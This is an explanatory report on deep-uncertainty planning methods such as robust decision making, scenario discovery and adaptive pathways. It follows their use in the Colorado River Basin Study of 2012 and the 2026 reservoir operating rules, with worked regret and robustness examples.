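# Deep-Uncertainty Planning for Rivers and Coasts: Its Track Record and What It Implies for AI Governance

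## What deep-uncertainty planning is and how to judge its record

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of methods for comparing plans when the people involved cannot agree on how likely different futures are. Analysts test each plan in many simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and use the results to improve the plan or choose among alternatives. Much of the early work came from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Water and flood agencies became some of the main users because they build things that last fifty or a hundred years in a climate changing at an unknown speed. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

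Governments now face a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence, where expert estimates of the dangers differ very widely. The track record to examine is in river and coastal planning, where governments have used these methods subject to real budgets, courts and elections.

### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to put on its uncertain quantities, or how to value the outcomes. People tend to forget the part about values, but two water agencies may share every forecast of a river and still disagree over whether a dry farm is worse than a dry suburb. A later textbook definition, reproduced in Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty*, also includes uncertainty that comes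 from the actions people take over time as unpredictable events occur. This addition matters little for rainfall but a good deal for reflexive uncertainty, where forecasts change the behaviour they describe.

Much uncertainty is not deep in this sense. A car insurer doesn't know which drivers will crash, but it can use data from millions of past claims to price the risk. Analysts run into trouble when they use the same methods without comparable data.

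The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the large dams on the Colorado River, explains this problem unusually clearly in its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026). In the ordinary risk analysis it describes, a simulation model takes a set of traces, each a possible sequence of river flows, and computes reservoir levels month by month. If Lake Powell, the reservoir behind Glen Canyon Dam, fell below 3,490 feet (the lowest level at which the dam can generate power) in 12 traces out of 100, analysts would report a 12 per cent risk.

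However, the percentage can change a great deal depending on how the 100 traces were chosen. One set may assume that the coming decades will resemble the last thirty years, another that flow will keep declining at its present rate with wilder swings. Hydrologists expect a drier river, but they have no agreed way to assign probabilities to how much drier it will be. A reader who rejects the assumption behind a set of traces has no reason to accept the percentage it produces. If the traces prove too optimistic, decision-makers will have ignored dangers they could have prepared for, and if they prove too pessimistic, decision-makers will have spent too much or imposed unnecessary cuts.

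### How robust decision making works

In robust decision making (RDM), a method that RAND developed, analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail, whereas forecasters start with the most likely future and look for the plan that suits it best. Lempert and colleagues treat RDM as an attempt to falsify the claim that a plan does well whatever happens. A computer searches for plausible counterexamples, and each search that finds none strengthens the claim.

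The work begins with framing the problem, which RAND organizes under the letters XLRM. X stands for external factors outside the decision-makers' control, such as rainfall or population growth. L stands for policy levers, the actions they could take. R stands for relationships, usually a simulation model that connects actions and external factors to results, and M stands for the measures the parties will use to judge those results. This step involves a good deal of politics, because analysts won't count damage to a fishery against a plan unless someone has listed the fishery's health among the measures.

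Analysts then simulate every plan in every future, where a future is one complete set of assumptions. For the Colorado River reservoir rules that are due to apply after 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation combined 400 flow traces with three sets of starting reservoir levels to produce 1,200 futures. The modellers ran each alternative through all of them, from January 2027 to December 2060. The futures have no assigned probabilities. They are meant to cover the range of possible conditions, including droughts worse than any on record, with as few gaps as possible.

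Choosing which futures to test is also the weakest part of the method. Lempert and colleagues advise including a future when in doubt, because an analyst can discard an implausible one later, but the plan is never tested against one that was left out. They conceded in 2003, though, that there were no accepted standards for judging whether a set of futures was good enough. It is easy to vary the numbers in a model but much harder to automate the exploration of different ideas about how the system works.

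Scenario discovery is a statistical search through thousands of results for the few conditions that best predict failure. The Bureau of Reclamation calculated 15 flow statistics for every future, including the driest single year and the average flow over the worst ten years. It tested them one at a time so that the result would be a single readable number. For each statistic, an algorithm found the cut-off at which about 90 per cent of the futures classed as safe really were safe. The analysts then kept the statistic that best predicted failures.

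One result was that, under an alternative named Supply Driven, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river goes through a ten-year drought averaging less than 11.9 million acre-feet (maf) a year (1 maf is about 1.23 cubic kilometres). The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 maf, so a repeat of those years would be enough to make that failure likely. The main attraction of the approach is that anyone can compare this finding with their own view of the river without having to accept a probability.

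Planners then report these vulnerabilities to the decision-makers, who compare each plan's cost with the futures in which it fails and ask how likely those futures would have to be to justify paying for extra protection. This step brings probabilities back into the analysis, after the debate has narrowed to a few conditions. Planners revise the plan, add futures that critics think are missing, and run the analysis again. When Lempert and colleagues applied the method to global sustainable development, they found no fixed strategy that was robust and turned to strategies that change as information arrives.

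An adaptive pathway is a strategy of that sort: a planned sequence of actions in which the later steps depend on what people observe. A signpost is the quantity they monitor, and a trigger is the value at which they should act. The trigger has to allow for lead time, the time between deciding on an action and having it in effect. Suppose a flood wall stops meeting its standard once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 15 years. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 12 centimetres during that time, so the trigger should be set at 38 centimetres or lower. At 12 millimetres a year, it should be set at 32 centimetres or lower. Buying the land early keeps the later choice open, at a cost, and economists call this a real option. There is a risk that decision-makers will only pretend to be adaptive so they can put off a hard choice, since a postponed decision looks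 much like a well-set trigger on paper.

### Regret, robustness and a worked example

Analysts who have simulated every plan in every future still need a way to score the results. Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. Lempert and colleagues take the formula from the statistician Leonard Savage and write it for performance, where more is better. For costs the sign turns round:

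$$\text{Regret}(j,f) = C(j,f) - \min_{j'} C(j',f)$$

Here C(j,f) is the cost of plan j in future f, and the minimum is over all the plans being considered. Savage's rule is to pick the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

The other common score is satisficing robustness, the share of futures in which a plan meets a stated goal. With n futures and a cost ceiling c, it is

$$\text{Robustness}(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,C(j,f_i) \le c\,\right]$$

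where the term in the sum is 1 if the plan stays within the ceiling in that future and 0 if it does not. The Bureau of Reclamation uses this kind of score. One of its goals is that Lake Powell should stay above 3,500 feet in every month of the simulation, and an alternative's robustness is the percentage of futures in which that happens.

The two scores can favor different plans. For example, an invented town on a tidal river is choosing among three plans and could face any of three futures. The costs below, also invented, are in millions and include construction and flood damage.

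| Plan | Mild future | Middling future | Severe future | Largest regret | Futures within a ceiling of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 2 of 3 |
| Modest plan | 20 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Large plan | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3 of 3 |

The lowest available cost is 0 in the mild future, 30 in the middling one and 60 in the severe one. Doing nothing therefore has regrets of 0, 10 and 40, the modest plan has regrets of 20, 0 and 10, and the large plan has regrets of 60, 30 and 0. The modest plan has the smallest maximum regret, at 20. But if the town cannot pay more than 65, the large plan is the most robust, because it is the only one that stays within that limit in all three futures.

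Neither answer is a mistake. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, examined eleven such scores and traced the disagreements to three choices: how to convert the raw results (into regrets, for instance, or into passes and fails), which futures to count, and how to combine the results into one number. The choice of score can change how two plans rank if each is better in some futures, but not if one is better in all of them. The paper recommends a pass-or-fail score for hard limits, and regret where the worry is overspending on things that turn out to be unnecessary. Someone still has to set the limit, and lowering the town's ceiling from 65 to 55 would take the large plan from passing in every future to passing in none.

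An ordinary calculation of average cost would also produce an answer for the town, but someone would first have to supply the odds, and their choice could determine which plan comes out cheapest. If the mild, middling and severe futures have chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, doing nothing is cheapest on average, at 22 against 28 for the modest plan. With chances of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, the modest plan is cheapest, and with 0, 10 and 90 per cent, the large plan is.

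Planners can also work out how likely the severe future would have to be for the large plan to have a lower average cost than the modest one. Here, the chance would have to be above 75 per cent. Council members who put it anywhere between 5 and 60 per cent disagree widely about the future, but if they are content to decide by average cost, they can all reject the large plan. The trade-off step can therefore help people agree on a decision even if they will never agree on a forecast.

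Counting futures still relies partly on odds. If the town counts the futures in which a plan's regret is 15 or less, doing nothing and the modest plan tie at two out of three. Adding a second mild future to the set puts doing nothing ahead by three to two, while adding a second severe one instead puts the modest plan ahead by the same margin. The Bureau of Reclamation presents its percentages as a way of ranking alternatives, not as chances of success, and it deliberately uses a broad range of futures. But the ranking can still depend on the mix, so whoever assembles the futures has some power over the result.

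Largest regret doesn't have that problem, since duplicates don't change a maximum, but it has others. Lempert and colleagues point out that the rule often fails to yield a single best plan, that participants can manipulate it by misstating their views, and that one remote catastrophe can dominate the calculation. They prefer to look for small regret over a wide range of futures and to describe openly the futures in which the chosen plan does badly.

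### Three places that tried it

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people. In 2012, the Bureau of Reclamation and seven US states published a study that tested plans for the river against 23,508 possible futures (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). In January 2026, the Bureau used the same family of methods in a draft environmental impact statement on how to run the reservoirs after 2026. US law requires this kind of analysis before a major federal decision.

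Louisiana is losing coastal land to the sea, and a state agency, the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority, updates a coastal master plan every few years. Its modellers score proposed levees, marshes and river diversions under several environmental scenarios, and the agency picks a set that fits a fixed budget.

Thames Estuary 2100 is the English Environment Agency's plan to protect London and the tidal Thames from flooding until the end of the century. It sets dates for raising the walls and for upgrading or replacing the Thames Barrier, which the agency can change as it observes the sea level.

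### What would count as success

An analysis can be excellent and make no difference, so the record has to be judged on more than technical quality. Four questions cover most of what matters:

1. Did the people with the power to decide use the analysis?
2. Did it change a choice they would otherwise have made?
3. Did that choice survive later budgets, lawsuits and elections?
4. Did outcomes improve?

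Many applications never get past use. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, by Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, catalogued 28 resources and 16 tools, with some bias towards water, and still described practical uptake as limited. Gold, Schlumberger and colleagues (2026) say the same of water planning, where one would expect uptake to be best, and partly blame scattered guidance. Other critics think the methods don't fully reflect the setting in which people make decisions, a complaint that Bonjean Stanton and Roelich took up in their review of applications, *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (2021). If they are right, better manuals won't help much. Colorado, Louisiana and the Thames are in any case unusual because large public agencies there took up the methods at all, so we can't infer much from success in those places about how often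 an average attempt succeeds.

Almost nobody can measure outcomes, though everyone would like to. Many of the benefits lie decades away, and flood defences exist to deal with rare events, so a long period without floods is almost no evidence of how good they are. A town whose defences fail in a 1-in-200-year flood has about a 78 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without flooding, compared with about 95 per cent for a town protected against anything short of a 1-in-1,000-year flood. If neither town flooded in that time, an observer would have very little evidence of which was better protected.

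Luck can also make a plan look worse than it was. If the invented town builds its modest plan and the mild future arrives, it will have spent 20 on defences it did not need. A critic could fairly call that money wasted, but the town's choice would have been no worse. Only one future happens, so the result is not enough to judge a plan designed for hundreds of possible futures.

The most useful test is therefore whether the analysis changed the agency's choice, which requires estimating what the agency would have decided without it. A council that already favoured a modest plan, commissioned a regret table and then built that plan has used the analysis without changing its decision. DMDU should also be compared with the conventional study that the agency would have bought for the same money. Managers will learn something from any competent river model, so DMDU deserves credit only for what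 the conventional study would have missed.

We can't observe what an agency would have decided without these methods, but some indirect evidence is available. An earlier draft of the plan shows what the agency favoured before it saw the results. A neighbouring agency with similar problems and conventional methods offers a rough comparison. Participants' recollections are weaker evidence, because most participants have a stake in the answer. Much of the published literature has the same weakness. Researchers at RAND, which developed RDM, helped run the Colorado analysis and wrote the account by Groves and colleagues, and the Bureau of Reclamation describes its own process. These are good sources on what the analysts did, but a signed decision or a budget line is better evidence of whether the analysis mattered.

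## How the 2012 Colorado River Basin Study tested the river's future

Seven US states and Mexico share the Colorado River under rules that allocate slightly more water than it carries in an average year. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 gave 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). A 1944 treaty allocated another 1.5 maf to Mexico, for a total of 16.5 maf. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) puts the whole basin's average natural flow (the flow with no dams or diversions) at about 16.4 maf for 1906 to 2011. The states had got by because the Upper Basin was not yet using its full share and because the reservoirs can hold about 60 maf, nearly four years of flow.

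The two basins meet at Lee Ferry in northern Arizona, where natural flow has averaged roughly 15 million acre-feet a year. Lake Powell, just upstream, helps the Upper Basin keep up its deliveries in dry years. Lake Mead, farther downstream behind Hoover Dam, supplies the Lower Basin. In December 2012 Lake Mead was about half full, with its surface at 1,118 feet. Under rules adopted in 2007, Arizona and Nevada would start to receive less water if the surface fell to 1,075 feet.

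The states requested the study in a February 2009 letter, and work ran from January 2010 to December 2012. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Colorado River Basin* (2013), Michael Connor, then head of the Bureau, said the study cost about $7 million, split roughly equally between the Bureau and the states. The study aimed to measure the gap between supply and demand up to 2060 and to compare ways of closing it. Connor stressed that it did not decide which of them to use.

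The Bureau first hired RAND to evaluate whether RDM would suit the river. It then adopted the method and brought RAND's researchers onto the study team in January 2012, two years into the three-year project.

### Building 23,508 futures

The analysts took river flows from four sources, which the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study, Technical Report G* (2012) describes in detail.

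| Source of the flows | Flow sequences | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| The past century, replayed from different starting years | 103 | 1,236 |
| Nearly 1,250 years of flow reconstructed from tree rings | 1,244 | 14,928 |
| Wet and dry spells from the tree rings, with volumes closer to the past century's | 500 | 6,000 |
| Climate models of a warming basin | 112 | 1,344 |

The Basin Study combined each of the 1,959 sequences with six demand scenarios, which ranged from slow growth to an economic boom and included two with stronger environmental protection. It ran each of these pairings under two assumptions about how the Bureau would operate Powell and Mead after the 2007 rules expired in 2026. One was that the Bureau would extend the rules, and the other was that it would return to the older policy. This produced 23,508 combinations.

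The number of futures is a poor measure of how well they cover the possibilities. Tree rings supplied 64 per cent of them and climate models less than 6 per cent, because the tree-ring record is long and climate simulations take a lot of computing power. To stop the tree rings from dominating, the analysts copied results from the smaller sets until each source counted equally. Equal weighting is still a choice, but when the analysts tried other weightings, the conditions that led to failure changed only modestly. This makes the findings about those conditions more credible, but not necessarily every percentage in the report.

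The Bureau then simulated each future month by month from 2012 to 2060 using its planning model, the Colorado River Simulation System (CRSS). The model represents 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users, with operating policy written as if-then rules. Its main weakness is that it treats users on many small upper tributaries as if they drew from larger rivers, so it understates Upper Basin shortages and overstates how much new measures would relieve them.

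### Where the existing system failed

The study tracked 30 summary measures, from hydropower to boating days, but two goals mattered most. The Upper Basin goal was for at least 75 million acre-feet to pass Lee Ferry in every ten-year period. The Lower Basin goal was to keep Lake Mead above 1,000 feet, the level of the lower intake then supplying Las Vegas.

With no new measures, both goals became harder to meet over time. Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet at least once in 13 per cent of futures between 2012 and 2026, and in 40 per cent between 2041 and 2060. Deliveries at Lee Ferry fell short in 2 per cent of futures in the early period and in 16 per cent in the later one.

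Scenario discovery then identified a few streamflow thresholds that described these failures. Lake Mead was vulnerable when natural flow at Lee Ferry averaged less than 15 maf from 2012 to 2060 and less than 13 maf over the driest eight years. The Upper Basin was vulnerable under drier conditions, when the long-run average fell below 13.8 maf and the eight-year average fell below 11.2 maf. These Upper Basin conditions held in 85 per cent of the futures in which Lee Ferry deliveries failed, and deliveries failed in 87 per cent of the futures that met them. Both conditions were needed, since many futures with a severe drought but a healthy long-run average had no shortfall.

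The analysts' most useful finding was that Lake Mead could be in trouble whether or not the climate models were right. A long-run flow slightly below the historical average and a bad drought would be enough. The Upper Basin's trouble came disproportionately from the climate models, so a sceptic could dismiss much of it.

### Four portfolios and their triggers

Between November 2011 and February 2012, the public submitted about 160 proposals for closing the gap between water supply and demand. The study team merged similar proposals and rated them on 17 criteria, including cost, legal difficulty and energy use. Stakeholders then used a software tool to build portfolios based on their priorities. Portfolio B was designed for dependable supply and included ocean desalination and a pipeline from the Missouri River basin. Portfolio C was designed for low energy use and river flows, and excluded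 the pipeline. Portfolio A included everything in either B or C, and Portfolio D included only what was in both.

| Portfolio | Possible yield by 2060 (maf a year) | Years with a Lee Ferry shortfall, 2041–2060 | Years with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, 2041–2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 7% | 19% |
| A: everything | 6.3 | 2% | 3% |
| B: dependable supply | 5.6 | 2% | 3% |
| C: environment | 4.7 | 3% | 5% |
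| D: common ground | 4.0 | 3% | 6% |

Building all of Portfolio A as soon as possible would eventually cost about $7.9 billion a year in 2012 dollars, and much of that would be wasted if the river stayed wet. So the modellers added a simulated manager to CRSS who introduced measures only when the signposts showed a need. To protect Lake Mead, the manager watched the lake's level and the average flow over the previous five years, with triggers at 1,040 feet and 13.35 maf, which gave about three years' warning. The manager could add at most four measures a year across the basin, and each measure remained in place once added.

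Adding measures this way lowered costs in milder futures. When the river flowed as it had over the past century, the median cost in 2060 was $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, depending on the portfolio. With the climate models' flows, it was $3.6 billion to $5.8 billion. In futures where supply declined, Portfolios A and B protected Lake Mead best but cost about $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year, compared with $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion for C.

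Three years' warning is too little if a desalination plant takes fifteen years to plan and build. The modellers therefore assumed that planning, permitting and construction for every option would begin in 2013, so that each would be ready as early as possible. The Bureau of Reclamation called this assumption obviously unrealistic and presented the results as a best case.

Some measures were worthwhile in most futures. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination as consistently effective. These are fairly conventional recommendations, and a simpler study might well have produced them too.

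### Bloom's extension

Evan Bloom, one of the RAND researchers on the team, extended the analysis in work published in 2015. Bloom measured regret as the volume of water by which a strategy missed the supply needed to hold Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Continuing current management had high regret in dry futures, and building everything had high regret in wet ones. Strategies with triggers did better across the range, although they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. More aggressive triggers missed the goals less often but widened the range of possible costs, so no setting was best for everyone.

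Bloom also asked how a planner should change their mind as the flows come in. The tool was Bayes' theorem:

$$P(k \mid \text{flows}) = \frac{P(k)\,L_k}{\sum_j P(j)\,L_j}$$

Here P(k) is the planner's starting probability for supply condition k, and L_k is how likely the observed flows would be if k were true. In Bloom's example, the planner starts with a 50 per cent chance of declining supply, 25 per cent for severely declining supply and 25 per cent for everything else. Suppose, with invented likelihoods, that a dry decade has a 20 per cent chance of occurring under declining supply, 40 per cent under severely declining supply and 5 per cent under everything else. After seeing one, the planner should revise the three probabilities to 47, 47 and 6 per cent. The milder conditions quickly become unlikely, but it takes much longer to tell declining supply from severely declining supply. In Bloom's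 simulation, the planner had ruled out the milder futures by 2040 but was still unsure which of the two dry ones was occurring.

That matters because the two call for different amounts of water. On a path of below-average flow with severe drought, Bloom's illustrative plan called for 2.1 maf a year of new supply or reduced demand by 2030. If the evidence by then pointed to severe decline, that figure rose to more than 3.6 maf for the following decade.

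The most striking result was a break-even probability, like the one for the invented town's large plan. If a planner puts the chance of severely declining supply at about 30 per cent or higher, the options in the 2012 study will probably not be enough, and the basin would need something more drastic, such as water markets, different pricing or new technology. The planner in Bloom's example started at 25 per cent. A dry decade would raise that to 30 per cent if it were only about 1.3 times as likely under severe decline as under the other futures taken together.

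### What the river did next

The dry decade with the record-low average of 11.8 maf was 2012 to 2021, the first ten years of the simulation. The Lower Basin's vulnerable condition has two parts, so the dry decade alone may not mean that the condition was met.

The drought half has almost certainly been met. An eight-year average of 13 maf means a total of 104 maf, and the whole decade produced only 118 maf. For every eight-year stretch within it to reach 104 maf, both the first two years and the last two would have had to average 7 maf or less, under half the normal flow. That would be very unusual, though the ten-year total alone doesn't rule it out.

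The long-run half of the condition covers the 49 years from 2012 to 2060, so its outcome is not yet known. The river would have to average about 15.8 maf from 2022 onwards to bring the average for the whole period up to 15 maf, and that is more than its historical average at Lee Ferry. The study cited projections that climate change would reduce flows from the upper river by about 9 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colorado River water supply to fall short of demand, study says*. A cut of that size would leave about 13.7 maf. The condition has therefore not been met in full, but it will be unless the river is unusually wet for four decades. At 13.7 maf, the long-run average would also fall below the Upper Basin's limit of 13.8 maf, although the ten-year figure is not enough to tell whether any eight-year stretch averaged less than 11.2 maf.

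The condition can also be met without the predicted failure happening. The modellers assumed no new measures, but later agreements called for leaving more water in Lake Mead.

If the river's flow averages 11.8 maf over ten years, at least one of the two five-year halves must average 11.8 maf or less, well below the flow signpost's trigger of 13.35 maf. The simulated manager would have started adding measures as soon as Lake Mead was also low enough.

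*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, a 2022 article, cites the drought's "unexpected severity and length" as evidence of deep uncertainty in the basin. Nothing in the past century's record was as dry as this decade, so replaying that record could not have produced it. The study's wider set of futures did include such conditions, with some averaging as little as 10 maf over the whole 49 years. But planners could have added tree-ring records and climate models to an ordinary risk analysis, so RDM deserves credit for the short description of the danger, not for the wider set.

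### Objections to the study

The Los Angeles Times reported that environmental groups praised parts of the study but said it overestimated population growth and so inflated demand. They had a point, because a growing population does not necessarily use more water. Tanya Trujillo of the Colorado River Board of California told the Senate subcommittee that southern Nevada had cut its use of river water by about 29 billion gallons (0.09 maf) between 2002 and 2012 while adding 400,000 residents.

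The objection most weakens the study's headline number, a gap of 3.2 maf a year by 2060 between the middle projections of supply and demand. Trujillo gave the full range as zero to almost 8 maf. The study was designed to avoid relying on one forecast, but Senator Mark Udall used the headline number as one when he told the hearing that demand was expected to outpace supply by 3.2 maf.

The vulnerable conditions depend less on the growth projections. The Upper Basin's vulnerable condition was not sensitive to which demand scenario the analysts used. The search also described Lake Mead's in terms of river flow, though demand substantially affected the lake's results after 2040. Demand mattered most for the water that Lower Basin states wanted beyond their legal shares, an amount that reached nearly 2.8 maf a year in some scenarios. Providing this water accounted for about $2.7 billion of Portfolio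 A's annual cost, and that is the part of the cost most open to doubt if the growth projections are wrong.

Circle of Blue's *Major Federal Study Sets Foundation for Colorado River Basin's Future* reported that the most disputed part of the study was which solutions counted as practical. It also judged the cost estimates too uncertain for much beyond comparing options. Connor conceded to the senators that some ideas might prove too expensive or technically infeasible. The best reply to these doubts is that Portfolio D, which left out the Missouri pipeline and many other disputed options, still cut the share of years with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet from 19 per cent to 6. The more contentious projects in A and B reduced that share by a further three percentage points. But D's figures are also optimistic, because they rest on the same assumption that all the planning would start in 2013.

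No portfolio reallocated water rights among the states. The team assessed many of the governance proposals qualitatively instead of simulating them, and the study carried a disclaimer that nothing in it affected anyone's legal entitlement. Senator Mike Lee of Utah welcomed this, saying the study was meant "to inform, but not to direct". The restriction can be defended on practical grounds, because the states were paying half the cost and sat on the steering team, and they would have had little reason to fund a challenge to their own shares.

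Darryl Vigil, who chaired a partnership of ten tribes with rights to the river, testified that the tribes had no seat on the study's steering team, although the Bureau of Reclamation notes that it invited tribal representatives to the team's meetings. Tribes in the basin already held recognised rights to divert more than 2.9 maf a year, but they were not using much of that water, and it went to other users. The partnership asked the Bureau to use CRSS to calculate how much those users depended on the unused water. The Bureau replied that the question was outside the scope of a first study and left it for later work.

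## How the Colorado analysis reached the river's operating rules, 2012 to 2026

The 2012 study described the conditions that would endanger the river, but it didn't require anyone to act on them. Over the next seven years the states, the federal government and Mexico made several agreements to use less water, and in August 2026 the Department of the Interior, the Bureau of Reclamation's parent department, replaced the operating rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead. The reservoirs were falling for most of that time, which could have persuaded decision-makers to save water without the study's 23,508 simulations. We can therefore credit the study only if a document shows decision-makers using it, or if an agreement has some feature that low reservoirs would not explain.

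### The agreements of 2014 to 2019

In 2014, the Bureau and four large city water suppliers started a pilot programme that paid farmers and other users to leave water in the river. That year, the Bureau also signed a memorandum with Lower Basin agencies on pilot drought measures. Minute 323, a 2017 agreement under the water treaty with Mexico, committed Mexico to take less water when Lake Mead was low, and to save more if the US states did likewise. The states did so in the 2019 Drought Contingency Plans. Arizona and Nevada accepted cuts starting at a lake level of 1,090 feet instead of 1,075, and California agreed for the first time to contribute if the lake fell further.

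All of this is consistent with the study, which had found conservation worthwhile in most futures and had warned that Lake Mead was vulnerable, but it is equally consistent with a response to the falling lake. Lake Mead stood at 1,118 feet when the study came out. By July 2014 it had dropped to its lowest level since it was first filling in the 1930s. It was then within ten feet of the level that would trigger compulsory cuts for Arizona and Nevada under the 2007 rules, which gave both states an obvious reason to negotiate.

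The design of the 2019 plans also offers little evidence that the negotiators borrowed from the study. The 2007 rules already tied cuts to the level of Lake Mead, and the 2019 plans added more lake levels that trigger cuts. The study's simulated manager also monitored the river's average flow over five years. A flow trigger in the 2019 plans would have been good evidence of borrowing, but they don't have one.

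The Bureau of Reclamation does not claim that DMDU produced these agreements either. An appendix to its draft environmental impact statement (EIS) lists earlier uses of DMDU on the river, including the 2012 study and some later research projects on Powell and Mead, but none of the agreements. The Bureau was explaining why it trusts the method, so it would have had good reason to mention the agreements if it thought the method had produced them. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) presents the 2014 memorandum and the 2019 plans as responses to drought, and Minute 323 as part of the two countries' cooperation on drought.

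The evidence shows only that the agreements of 2014 to 2019 came after the study, though the study may have influenced them in undocumented ways. The seven states had paid for half of it, and staff who have spent three years working on the same river model probably find it easier to bargain afterwards. But a conventional study that used the same model would have had much the same effect.

They also weren't enough. The Department of the Interior concedes that storage in the two lakes kept falling and that since 2021 it has had to take extraordinary measures to protect Glen Canyon Dam.

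### How DMDU became the framework of the draft EIS

The analysis's influence is much easier to trace in the rules that apply after 2026. The 2007 rules were about to expire, and the Department needed an EIS to replace them, so the Bureau had to publish some comparison of alternatives. It could have used ordinary risk analysis, as it says it did for its 2024 revision of the expiring rules. It chose DMDU for the longer-term rules because nobody could say how likely the different rates of drying were.

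The Bureau first had to teach people the method, so it ran six training webinars between May and November 2023 for states, tribes, cities, irrigation districts, environmental groups and Mexico. Late that year it opened a public website, built with the company Virga Labs, where anyone could design a rule for releasing water from Lake Powell or for cutting deliveries in the Lower Basin. The site tested the rule in thousands of possible futures. Users chose what counted as acceptable performance, and the site showed how often the rule met that standard and which conditions made it fail.

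By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. The number of strategies had passed 500 by the time the site closed in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026), a chapter of the final EIS. The Bureau did not count use of the site as formal comment, but it drew on the results. It credits the tool with a major role in shaping the Lake Powell releases and Lower Basin cuts in the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative, which began as a proposal from a group of conservation organizations. The Bureau, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service also used the tool to set the goals behind the Lake Powell releases in the Enhanced Coordination alternative.

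This is better evidence than anything from 2014 to 2019 because the Bureau names the tool, the alternatives, and the parts of those alternatives that the tool affected, though the Bureau is still reporting on its own tool.

Specialists spent much longer deciding what to measure. An EIS covers everything that dam operations might affect, from hydropower to endangered fish, and the Bureau calls each one a resource. From May 2024, experts on each resource met three to six times to agree on thresholds for good and bad performance. Some resources needed their own models, for water temperature, smallmouth bass or blowing dust. Every alternative was tested against the same 1,200 futures, and the draft EIS contained over 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability across 17 resources. The Bureau notes that some resources may never have had a numerical measure of performance before.

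### A drought the river has already had

One of those analyses examined the Supply Driven alternative, which all seven states were considering in 2025. Under this plan, the Bureau would base each year's release from Lake Powell mainly on 65 per cent of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. The draft EIS found that this plan would likely let the lake drop below 3,500 feet in a ten-year drought with flows averaging less than 11.9 maf a year. Flows from 2012 to 2021 averaged 11.8 maf a year.

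Rough arithmetic suggests why a plan that ties releases to the river's supply could still drain Lake Powell. With flow steady at 11.8 maf, the release would be about 7.7 maf, leaving 4.1 maf for Upper Basin use and evaporation above the dam. If those came to 4.6 maf, Lake Powell would lose almost half a million acre-feet a year, or nearly 5 maf over the decade. In August 2026, Lakes Powell and Mead together held only 12.5 maf. The formula's three-year average also responds slowly when the river is drying. After years of 14, 12 and 10 maf, it gives a release of 7.8 maf, or 78 per cent of the latest year's flow.

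The 11.9 maf cut-off is a good guide to when the plan is safe but a less reliable guide to when it fails. The goal covered every month until 2060, so a future with one bad month counted as a failure. The analysts also applied their 90 per cent standard only to futures on the wetter side of the cut-off. The gap of 0.1 maf between the cut-off and the record is less than 1 per cent, too small to support a strong conclusion by itself.

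Even so, the finding is alarming, because it puts the limit of safety at about the driest decade on record. Recent ten-year averages are not far above that, at 12.8 maf for the decade to 2023, 12.6 to 2024 and 12.1 to 2025. The winter of 2025–26 had the lowest snowpack on record, and if the flow in 2026 is more than about 2 maf lower than in 2016, the next average will be below 11.9 maf.

After the draft EIS came out, the states moved away from the Supply Driven idea in their talks. The stress test may have caused this, but the evidence shows only that one followed the other, as in earlier cases. The Bureau gives no reason for the change, and the states had never fully agreed on the idea. A memo from a state's negotiator citing the 11.9 figure would show that the stress test was the cause.

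### The preferred option was not the safest for Lake Powell

The Bureau of Reclamation published the draft environmental impact statement (EIS) on 9 January 2026 with no preferred alternative, so that the states could keep negotiating. The Bureau's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* page lists 18,127 submissions in response, most of them form letters. The states did not reach a deal. In the spring the Department developed a preferred alternative, and the final EIS, published on 31 July, compared it with the others.

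The final EIS groups its main results by how dry the river is between 2027 and 2036. The driest group, "critically dry", covers futures in which flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year, at least 15 per cent below the worst decade on record. For each plan, the table shows the share of months in those futures when Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, and the largest cut to the Lower Basin and Mexico that the modellers allowed.

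| Alternative | Months above 3,500 feet | Largest cut (maf a year) | Usual range of Lake Powell releases (maf a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 4.0 | 5.0–11.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 72% | 3.0 | 4.7–10.8 |
| Preferred option, as modelled | 62% | 3.6 | 5.0–12.0 |
| Supply Driven | 35% | 2.1 | 4.7–12.0 |
| Basic Coordination | 20% | 1.48 | 7.0–9.5 |

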